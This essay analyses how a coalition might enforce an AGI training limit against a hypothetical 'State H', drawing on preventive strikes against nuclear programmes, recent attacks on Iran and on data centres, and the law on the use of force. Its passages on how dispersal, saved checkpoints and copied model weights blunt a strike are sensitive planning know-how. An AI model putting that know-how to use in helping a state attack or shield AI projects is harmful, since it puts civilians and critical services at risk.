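In August 2026 CNAS, a Washington think tank, published nine recommendations for American policymakers on competing with China over AGI. One was to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Others were to talk to China about AGI, track the resources that go into it, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China built it first.

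An exercise of this kind does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might make officials more cautious. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a related exercise about a Chinese crash programme for AGI, participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, including some from an American company that was asking for government support. Officials deciding whether to sabotage a real project would face the same problem with much less time.

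CNAS is also more sceptical than the MAIM theorists about what a winner would gain. It argues that a state with AGI might not always succeed in turning it into wealth and military power, and that AGI is less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. If so, both sides have less reason to attack.

The press made the study sound like a call for military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described its author, Jacob Stokes, as having the "brilliant idea" of bombing Chinese data centres. TechRadar's headline was blunter: *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Yet both articles quote Stokes discussing cyber sabotage as an option that might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and TechRadar quotes him calling physical attacks the most dangerous option.

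The Chinese newspaper Global Times compared such talk to terrorism in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* and said that some of the ideas might later become official policy. It warned that any country's supercomputers or power grids could become targets once others labelled them a strategic threat. This was a newspaper's reaction, not the Chinese government's. But if officials in Beijing took the headlines literally, they might think an American attack was closer than it was, and they could not learn how to avoid one from an unofficial threat of this kind.

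### Rivals and coalitions

MAIM is a stand-off in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A coalition enforcing a treaty against State H is in a different position, even if it uses the same kinds of sabotage.

| | Rivals under MAIM | Coalition enforcing a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for sabotage | A bid for dominance, as each rival judges it | A state crosses an agreed limit |
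| Who has accepted limits | Nobody, unless the rivals make a separate agreement | Every party |
| What the target could sabotage in return | The attacker's own AI projects | Mostly other things, since the parties have stopped their largest training runs |
| How the target can end the attacks | It may have to guess | It can meet published conditions |

The coalition can make a more convincing offer than a rival could, because H would be under the same limit as its attackers if it stopped. When a state gives in to a rival, the rival may carry on. A coalition whose founders kept their own large models would lose some of this advantage.

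MAIM might also fail to stop rivals from losing control of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher point out that two rivals that no longer feared domination might still rush to build it for economic reasons. They judge the risk of war to be high in a world held back by threats of sabotage and low under a coordinated halt. To move from threats to a halt, they suggest that rivals could turn their unwritten limits into a formal agreement, ban data centres in bunkers and on submarines, and scrap some of their chips so that nobody could break out quickly.

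In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, starts from Yudkowsky's proposal that treaty members should destroy a rogue data centre. The proposal assumes that others can recognise a certain level of AI progress and interrupt it, and that interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. Barnett and Scher cite Abecassis's essay in doubting that AI meets the conditions for deterrence. They say a red line must be clear, known to both sides and possible to monitor, and must correspond to something the threatening state really wants to prevent.

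Publishing the limit that triggers sabotage changes how states behave both below and above it. Suppose a rival will sabotage training runs above a secret limit, which is equally likely to be 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^25 then carries a one-in-three risk of sabotage, and a run of 2 × 10^26 a two-in-three risk. A cautious government might avoid both runs, while a reckless one might attempt both. If the rival announces a limit of 10^26, any government can safely attempt the smaller run and should expect sabotage if it attempts the larger. The announcement makes accidental conflict less likely, but lets governments train models right up to the limit. The rival will also lose credibility if it does not respond to a run above the limit.

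### More states making the threat

Another proposal would put computing under an international body and spread the threat more widely by giving that body and every participating country significant capabilities of their own. A single reluctant government could not then block a response. If each of five states independently had a 60 per cent chance of acting against a real violation, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99 per cent.

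The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each state has a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of five does so is 9.6 per cent a year and 64 per cent over ten years. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken or most eager one decides for everybody. The MIRI draft has the same problem, because it lets a single party take protective action without waiting for the Council.

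If a coalition required two of its five members to agree before anyone acted, it would still respond to 91 per cent of real violations, and the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to about 0.4 per cent a year. In practice the risk would fall by less, because allies share intelligence and can all believe the same unreliable defector.

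## What military strikes have achieved

If sanctions and sabotage both failed, a coalition could bomb State H's data centre. No government has openly bombed a data centre to stop a training run, so the best evidence on whether this would work comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states that had no nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. Such attacks rarely end a programme for good, and their success is usually measured by how long they delay the target from getting the weapon.

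### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but many American officials later admired it, and in 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed that it had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years.

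Israel had tried sabotage first. Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel bombed the reactor's core in 1979 while it awaited shipment in a French port. The explosion damaged the core without destroying it, and France delivered the reactor anyway.

The 1981 raid achieved more, because France never rebuilt the reactor. But Saddam Hussein responded by trying harder to build a bomb. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), he released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison to work on a secret bomb programme that Jafar eventually ran. The nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis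 to hide the heat from their buildings and to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing.

Ten weeks after the raid, US State Department analysts judged that Israel had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent (2021).

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used several new Iraqi sources to write a history of the Iraqi programme. She found that the raid on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

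Some witnesses disagree with Braut-Hegghammer about what existed before the raid. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably safer to rely on because it does not depend on a single witness.

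Iraq's nuclear programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, but bombing alone was not enough to end it. American aircraft heavily damaged some nuclear plants in 1991 but missed others because nobody in Washington knew that they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled the rest.

### The missing comparison

Any estimate of how long Israel's raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on a guess about what the reactor would have produced. Reiter collected several estimates of how much plutonium it could have made each year. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium instead, and Jafar estimated in 1990 that it would have enough for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The delays below take January 1993 as that date. They also assume that Osirak would have started in January 1982, that inspectors would have noticed nothing, and that Iraq needed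 5 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, the amount for a very sophisticated design.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg | Delay caused by the raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | 10.4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 9.8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 8.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years | 6 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | – | 10 to 30 years | 1 year at most; at worst, the raid sped Iraq up by 19 years |

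Reiter thinks even the slower estimates are too generous, because Iraq could not have hidden the work. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, its engineers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were there every day, and inspectors would probably have installed cameras. The reactor would also have used up its fuel unusually fast, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped providing it.

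If Reiter is right, Osirak would never have produced a bomb, and the reactor Israel destroyed was harmless as long as France and the inspectors were watching it. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because the raid had forced it to use a technology it could not master. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to design the weapon itself, which would have delayed them whether they used plutonium or enriched uranium.

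The raid's effect on Iraq's timetable depends on when Saddam would have started a secret programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. Reiter admits that successful inspections might eventually have driven him to start one, though probably later than the raid did. The evidence favours a short delay or none, but it does not rule out a longer one.

### Syria, 2007

Israel's second raid of this kind was much more successful. In September 2007 its aircraft bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, where North Korea was helping the Syrian government build a reactor. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. He refused because he expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning or a public justification.

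Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened, and he did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site. Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* describes how the government then obstructed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for years. The agency could say only that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

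After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let IAEA inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Israel had bombed a reactor under construction (Al-Monitor, 2026). The agency also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been "almost completed", and inspectors found the plant where Syria had made the fuel, according to a second Al-Monitor report (2026).

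Israel had therefore identified the right building and struck it just in time. The fuel survived, but Syria could not turn it into plutonium without a reactor. There is no public evidence that Assad tried to build another in his remaining 17 years in power. Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that some research and storage sites survived but were mostly inactive.

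It is also unclear what would have happened without this strike, since civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and might have ended the programme anyway. But the reactor was nearly complete in 2007 and could have run for about three years before the war. The Islamic State group captured the surrounding area in 2014 and would have captured the reactor too. On the available evidence, this is the strongest case for a preventive strike.

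### Iraq, 1998

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. They said they wanted to weaken its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Fuhrmann could identify only one target relevant to nuclear weapons, a plant that housed machine tools useful for developing centrifuges.

The bombing did not delay Iraq's nuclear programme, because Iraq had already ended it in 1991. But it did disrupt inspections. The inspectors left just before the attack, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. Western intelligence agencies therefore lacked their best source of evidence when they made their disastrous judgements about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

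### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days from 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iran's government counted over 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

President Trump said the attacks had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. According to Foreign Affairs (2025), a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. In July 2025, the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at up to two years.

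These estimates can differ so widely because they measure different things. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran would need years to rebuild plants of that size, but it could make a few bombs with far less equipment if it still had its enriched uranium. Inspectors estimate that about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the 440.9 kilograms Iran had would be enough for ten.

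Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not account for that uranium, or for another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people thought the most enriched material was still near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to inspect that plant for the first time on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

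The delay did not satisfy Israel and the United States for long, and on 28 February 2026 they attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the main targets as Iran's leaders, its armed forces and the nuclear sites that had survived the attacks of June 2025. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting the nuclear programme never began.

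By November Iran was refusing regular monitoring as long as Trump threatened more attacks. Iranian officials also accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as a legal pretext for attacking, since both wars followed critical IAEA findings. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the offer could turn inspectors into spies. A coalition that paid informants to report on AI projects might find it harder to persuade State H to admit monitors.

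Much of the expertise survived as well. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* notes that the nuclear centre at Isfahan employs thousands of scientists, so even the deaths of a dozen senior ones would leave many people who understood the work. By late 2026 there was no public sign that Iran had built a bomb. That could mean the bombing worked, or that Iran never decided to build one.

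Analysts also disagree about what other governments learned. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how a state that could build a bomb quickly but has not done so may deter its enemies or prompt them to attack while they still can. Iran's enemies attacked, which gives the next state a reason to finish a bomb in secret. Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, still think that Washington can discourage would-be nuclear states. Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, goes further and argues that the strikes may have strengthened the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both papers were written before the second war and the collapse of inspections, which make their optimism harder to defend.

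### Patterns across the attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important buildings were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and al-Kibar, so the peacetime result rests on very little evidence.

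Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the most successful attackers had struck long before the threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify in law. One reason is that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main building and on foreign suppliers. Iran had spread its programme over many sites and trained enough people to rebuild them, so in 2012 the two researchers doubted that bombing it would work.

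Braut-Hegghammer offers a similar explanation in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country at the start of its research may decide after an attack that rebuilding costs too much. If a country is partway through, an attack makes a bomb more expensive to develop, but its leaders may want the bomb more, to deter another attack. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade divided leaders that they need the bomb. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, and three or four cases can't support a much stronger claim.

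The cases are also a biased sample, because governments are more likely to bomb targets they can find and expect to destroy. If they had bombed every programme that worried them, the average result would probably have been worse.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) examines when states attack nuclear programs, using every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States attacked or considered attacking mainly when they had fought the target before or when the target had a highly authoritarian government. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference. Other researchers later reproduced the main result about past conflict from the same data, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the explanation.

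In 2012 the two researchers used this finding to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than newspapers suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. The two countries exchanged missile fire and air strikes in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the following year. The bombing was consistent with the theory that direct conflict makes such attacks more likely, although the 2012 forecast had underestimated the risk.

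If the pattern applied to AI, governments would be most inclined to bomb an old enemy's data centre. The coalition might leave an ally's reckless laboratory alone, even though it could be just as dangerous to everyone.

### Attacks that governments decided against

The United States considered and rejected two attacks on China's nuclear program, which is the clearest evidence that the expected consequences of an attack restrain governments. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration's options for stopping China's first bomb included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and attacking the plants with small nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann thinks Washington held back partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers also rejected an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test.

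The Soviet Union faced a harder choice in 1969, when it considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict. China already had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying them all. Moscow decided against the strike. A state with nuclear weapons can still be attacked, but the attacker risks nuclear retaliation if even one warhead survives.

In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war". North Korea probably had at most one or two bombs, but it could deter an attack without them because thousands of its artillery pieces were within range of greater Seoul. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* (1997), American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South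 Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in South Korea, warned that after an Osirak-style raid the North Koreans "will be coming south".

Instead of bombing North Korea, the United States made a deal that froze the country's plutonium programme for about eight years. That was longer than any delay that bombing is known to have caused, except in Syria. But the deal also failed in the end, because North Korea kept its scientists and later built its bombs.

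Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics suggest that fear of retaliation rarely deters attacks, while these histories suggest that it sometimes does. Both can be true, because a government that feels threatened enough may consider an attack despite the danger, which counts as a case in their data, and then reject it because of that danger. For an AI coalition, the final decision matters more than whether officials discussed an attack.

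State H has no nuclear weapons, but it might have missiles aimed at a neighbour that belongs to the coalition. The neighbour would then want a say in any attack, and might leave the coalition if it didn't get one.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power supplies. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud-computing companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

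Large data centres are evidently easy to damage. They are big and close to the surface, and drones can put them out of action without destroying every computer inside. Fordow was inside a mountain, so the United States needed its largest conventional bombs to reach it.

Iran's drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers that many people relied on, whatever its intended target there. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports disruption to about 60 of Amazon's services in the region. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost access to banking, payments, taxis and food delivery. It adds that the American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run a version of the AI model Claude. Nobody has disclosed whether the strikes affected military work.

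Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates among three groups of data centres so that customers can keep working if one fails. Iran's attack disabled two of them at once. If State H trained its model in a building that also ran its hospital records and banking systems, a coalition air strike that stopped the training would stop those services too, and H's government might put them together for that reason.

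The attack also shows how a target can retaliate against countries other than its attackers. Iran was responding to Israel and the United States, but it hit data centres in two smaller Gulf states that host American forces. If the coalition bombed H, members with large data centres would be similarly exposed.

### What a strike would delay in State H

State H resembles Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 in the ways that made those attacks easier. Its chips may all be in one building, and it can't make replacements. Iran made its own centrifuges, whereas H would have to buy another 50,000 chips and build somewhere to put them, which could take as little as four months. How long a strike delayed H would therefore depend on whether the coalition could stop everyone from selling it chips. Similarly, much of the delay after Israel bombed Osirak came from France's refusal to rebuild the reactor.

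A strike would do less if it came after training had started. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Suppose H is halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP, with 29 days left, and a strike destroys 90 per cent of its chips. The remaining 5,000 would finish the run from a saved copy in about 289 days, so the coalition would gain roughly eight and a half months. If only 1,000 chips survived, H would need nearly four years. But those 1,000 could still take a new run to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so even a very destructive strike would hardly enforce the legal limit.

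Bombing the data centre after training has finished would achieve almost nothing against the model, because H could send copies to a dozen embassies in an afternoon. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes and fits on one portable drive. Iran's uranium was also small enough to move, but it could not be copied. H would need far fewer chips to run the model than to train it, though it would need more to run many copies at once.

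H would probably prepare for an attack, as Iraq and Iran did. It could divide its chips among 50 sites with 1,000 each, which would be hard to identify by satellite. Spreading out the training would slow H down even before a strike. But it would make a later strike much less effective, and the coalition would no longer know what it had missed.

The engineers would survive a night attack on an empty building, and they could carry on with chips rented abroad if they found a supplier. They would also keep what they had learned from their failed experiments. Braut-Hegghammer attributes this advantage to countries that have mastered a technology. In AI, the gap between those countries and others may be narrower because researchers publish many of their methods.

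China and the United States would be very different targets from State H. They have the engineers to rebuild, many sites, nuclear weapons and allies who could suffer in a war, and China makes some of its own chips. A strike would probably gain a coalition the most time against a small country that had recently bought its chips and not yet used them, though that country would also be the furthest from building superintelligence.

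## When international law permits force

The first legal question is whether an attack on State H's data centre would count as force. If so, the coalition would need authority from the UN Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence.

### What counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Bombing a data centre is clearly force, even if the building is empty. Sabotage can be force too. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of cyber warfare by a group of legal experts, treats an operation that damages or destroys objects as force, and the experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force.

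Governments have been more cautious. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force. A UN working group spent five years discussing how international law applies to computer networks. The group dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force because some members objected, according to The National (2026).

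Corn and Jensen come closer than most lawyers to the question of attacking an AI programme. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train its models. They think this would probably not count as force, because it breaks nothing. It could still violate the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another on matters that the second may decide for itself. Much depends on the saboteur's intent. Secretly spoiling a model might be lawful, but it might not be if the aim were to dictate China's policy.

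Sabotage under the MIRI draft is harder to defend because the draft requires the attacker to make a public statement, which would be good evidence of coercion.

In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. So if the coalition had no right to bomb State H, it would also have no right to threaten to do so.

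Force on a state's territory is lawful if its government agrees to it. A government that wanted help against a private AI laboratory could invite the coalition in. Parties to the MIRI draft also arguably consent in advance to action on their own soil. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. State H has not consented, and the parties cannot remove its protection by promising one another not to treat a strike as aggression, because Article 103 of the UN Charter makes a member's duties under the Charter override its other treaties.

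### The Security Council's powers

Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Security Council much more freedom than any single state has. Once the Council finds a "threat to the peace", it can order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. The Charter doesn't define the phrase, and the Council has applied it to civil wars, terrorism and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council could apply it to State H's training run even if H had broken no law and intended no harm.

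The founders of the UN expected the Security Council to have its own forces, which members would supply by special agreement. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) points out that no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did in November 1990 when it allowed them to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for the protective actions in their draft. But Chapter VII gives this power to the Security Council, whereas their Article XII gives it to any party with credible evidence. According to Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), force in the global interest requires a Council mandate, so a coalition that claims to act for all humanity especially needs one.

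A mandate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it can vote on enforcement and so block action against itself. On 11 March 2026, for example, the Council demanded that Iran stop attacking seven neighbouring countries, but the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli attack that had started the war (Khachatryan, 2026, *The Best Available Self-Defense*). The United States could have vetoed any text that did.

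When its permanent members agree, the Security Council can make rules for countries that have refused a treaty. In April 2004, shortly after Pakistan's nuclear smuggling network came to light, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution required every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined the NPT, but the resolution bound them because all UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

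A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could require State H to license large training runs by private companies whether or not it joined the coalition, which would avoid the consent rule in treaty law. Resolution 1540 is a limited model, however, because it covers private groups but not governments' own weapons programmes, and it does not authorise force against a state that ignores it. Several governments also complained that 15 countries were legislating for everyone else.

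If a veto blocks the Council, the UN General Assembly can meet under the Uniting for Peace procedure, which it created in 1950 during the Korean War. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* finds it plausible that the Assembly could support force in this way. The 1950 resolution lets the Assembly recommend armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but for a threat to the peace it mentions only "collective measures". That wording is awkward for a coalition trying to stop an AI training run that has harmed nobody, because such a run would at most be a threat.

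### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defender must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Allies may help the victim, which lawyers call collective self-defence.

Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to wait until an attack has begun before using force in self-defence. Many lawyers think a state may act slightly earlier, and they usually cite a dispute from 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. An American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming,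 leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

Lawyers have added two conditions, that any act of self-defence must be necessary and that it must be proportionate. Under a standard definition quoted in *JUSTICE* (2026), a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, force is necessary only if the state has no other remedy, and proportionate only if it does not go beyond what that necessity requires.

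The main argument now is over what "imminent" means. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, distinguishes two readings, according to Middle East Eye. On the temporal reading, an attack is imminent when it is about to happen. On the causal reading, it is imminent when an enemy has the intent and the means to attack and the victim has its last chance to stop it, even if the attack is some way off.

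Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, has defended the causal reading for more than twenty years. He argues that a state may strike in the "last possible window of opportunity" if an attack is almost certain and the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to it.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser standard in 2012. His principles concern armed groups such as al-Qaeda, which may attack at any moment without massing troops on a border. To decide whether an attack is imminent, he would weigh how immediate and probable the threat is, whether the attack is part of a pattern of continuing attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether the state could stop it later with less damage. The state would not have to know where or how the attack would come. The British and Australian governments endorsed this approach in 2017.

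*A More Secure World* (2004), the report of a 16-member High-level Panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, takes a narrower view. It accepts that a state may act alone against an imminent attack. If the danger is more distant, as when a hostile country is acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there will still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. The panel rejected a right to act alone in such cases because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

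### What governments have accepted

States can change the law of self-defence by what they do and accept, so their reactions to past attacks matter. In Resolution 487 of June 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrow reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council imposed no penalty, and Israel paid no compensation.

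In September 2002 President George W. Bush's government said in its *National Security Strategy* that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and states with weapons of mass destruction. The United States would act even if it did not know when or where an enemy would attack. But its formal legal case for invading Iraq in March 2003 relied mainly on old Security Council resolutions rather than on this doctrine. Britain's case relied entirely on those resolutions.

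In June 2025 Israel told the Security Council that its attack on Iran was a last resort in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four governments that have supported this test: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly opposed any widening of Article 51, so the support of four governments cannot make the test customary law.

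The United States defended the attack of February 2026 differently. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March, it said it was acting both in self-defence and in collective defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). A State Department legal statement in April described the operation as part of a continuing war with Iran. If that were right, the United States would not have needed to show that a new attack was imminent.

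Most international lawyers were unconvinced. Finucane's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) concluded that the American letter failed to identify a legal basis. AP's *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law* (2026) reported that Guterres told the Council the strikes broke international law. Even Schmitt, who had been open to a defence of the 2025 attack, saw no defence for a new attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) took the minority view that the operations were justified.

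Several governments were more forgiving than lawyers. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen note that Canada and Australia supported the attack on Iran within hours. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the attack did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it.

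Shany and Cohen see this as a return to the view that force can be "illegal but legitimate", which some Western governments held about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. They worry that states could easily abuse this view. In Just Security, a group of critics replied that the two attackers could not claim even that excuse, because they had not asked the Council or the General Assembly for support or proposed a rule that they would let other states use against them.

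An AI coalition could do better on both counts by putting its evidence about State H to a vote, even one it expected to lose, and by accepting the same inspections and penalties for its own members. That wouldn't make an attack lawful, but it would make the coalition's motives easier to believe. The coalition would be unwise to rely on the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, as Scher and colleagues do in support of Article XII, because most lawyers who wrote about those strikes thought them illegal.

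### State H's training run

Suppose the coalition learns that State H will start a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. The run will take 58 days, and H has refused inspections. H has never attacked anyone, and its government says it wants the model for medicine and industry.

The coalition has no case on the strict reading of Article 51, because H has not attacked. The coalition also fails the *Caroline* test, because it has ten weeks to deliberate. Bethlehem's list gives its case slightly more support.

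| What Bethlehem would weigh | State H's planned run |
|---|---|
| Immediacy of the threat | The run ends in about ten weeks; nobody knows when harm would follow, if it did |
| Probability of an attack | Low, since H has shown no intention of attacking |
| Pattern of continuing attacks | None |
| Likely harm | Possibly the death of everyone |
| Later chances to act with less damage | Several before the run ends, almost none once H has copied the model |

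*JUSTICE* also published a defence of Israel's 2025 attack that uses several of these considerations and relies heavily on Iran's long record of violence through allied armed groups. State H has no such record, so the coalition would have to base its case almost entirely on the scale of the harm.

Probability would also be a problem. Suppose two independent sources have flagged H's site, so that it is about 81 per cent likely to hold a secret AI project, and suppose such a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that a strike would prevent a catastrophe is at most about 8 per cent. Schmitt would permit force only if an attack were almost certain. Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor on his list should carry, so a government could use the list to argue that 8 per cent is enough when everyone might die.

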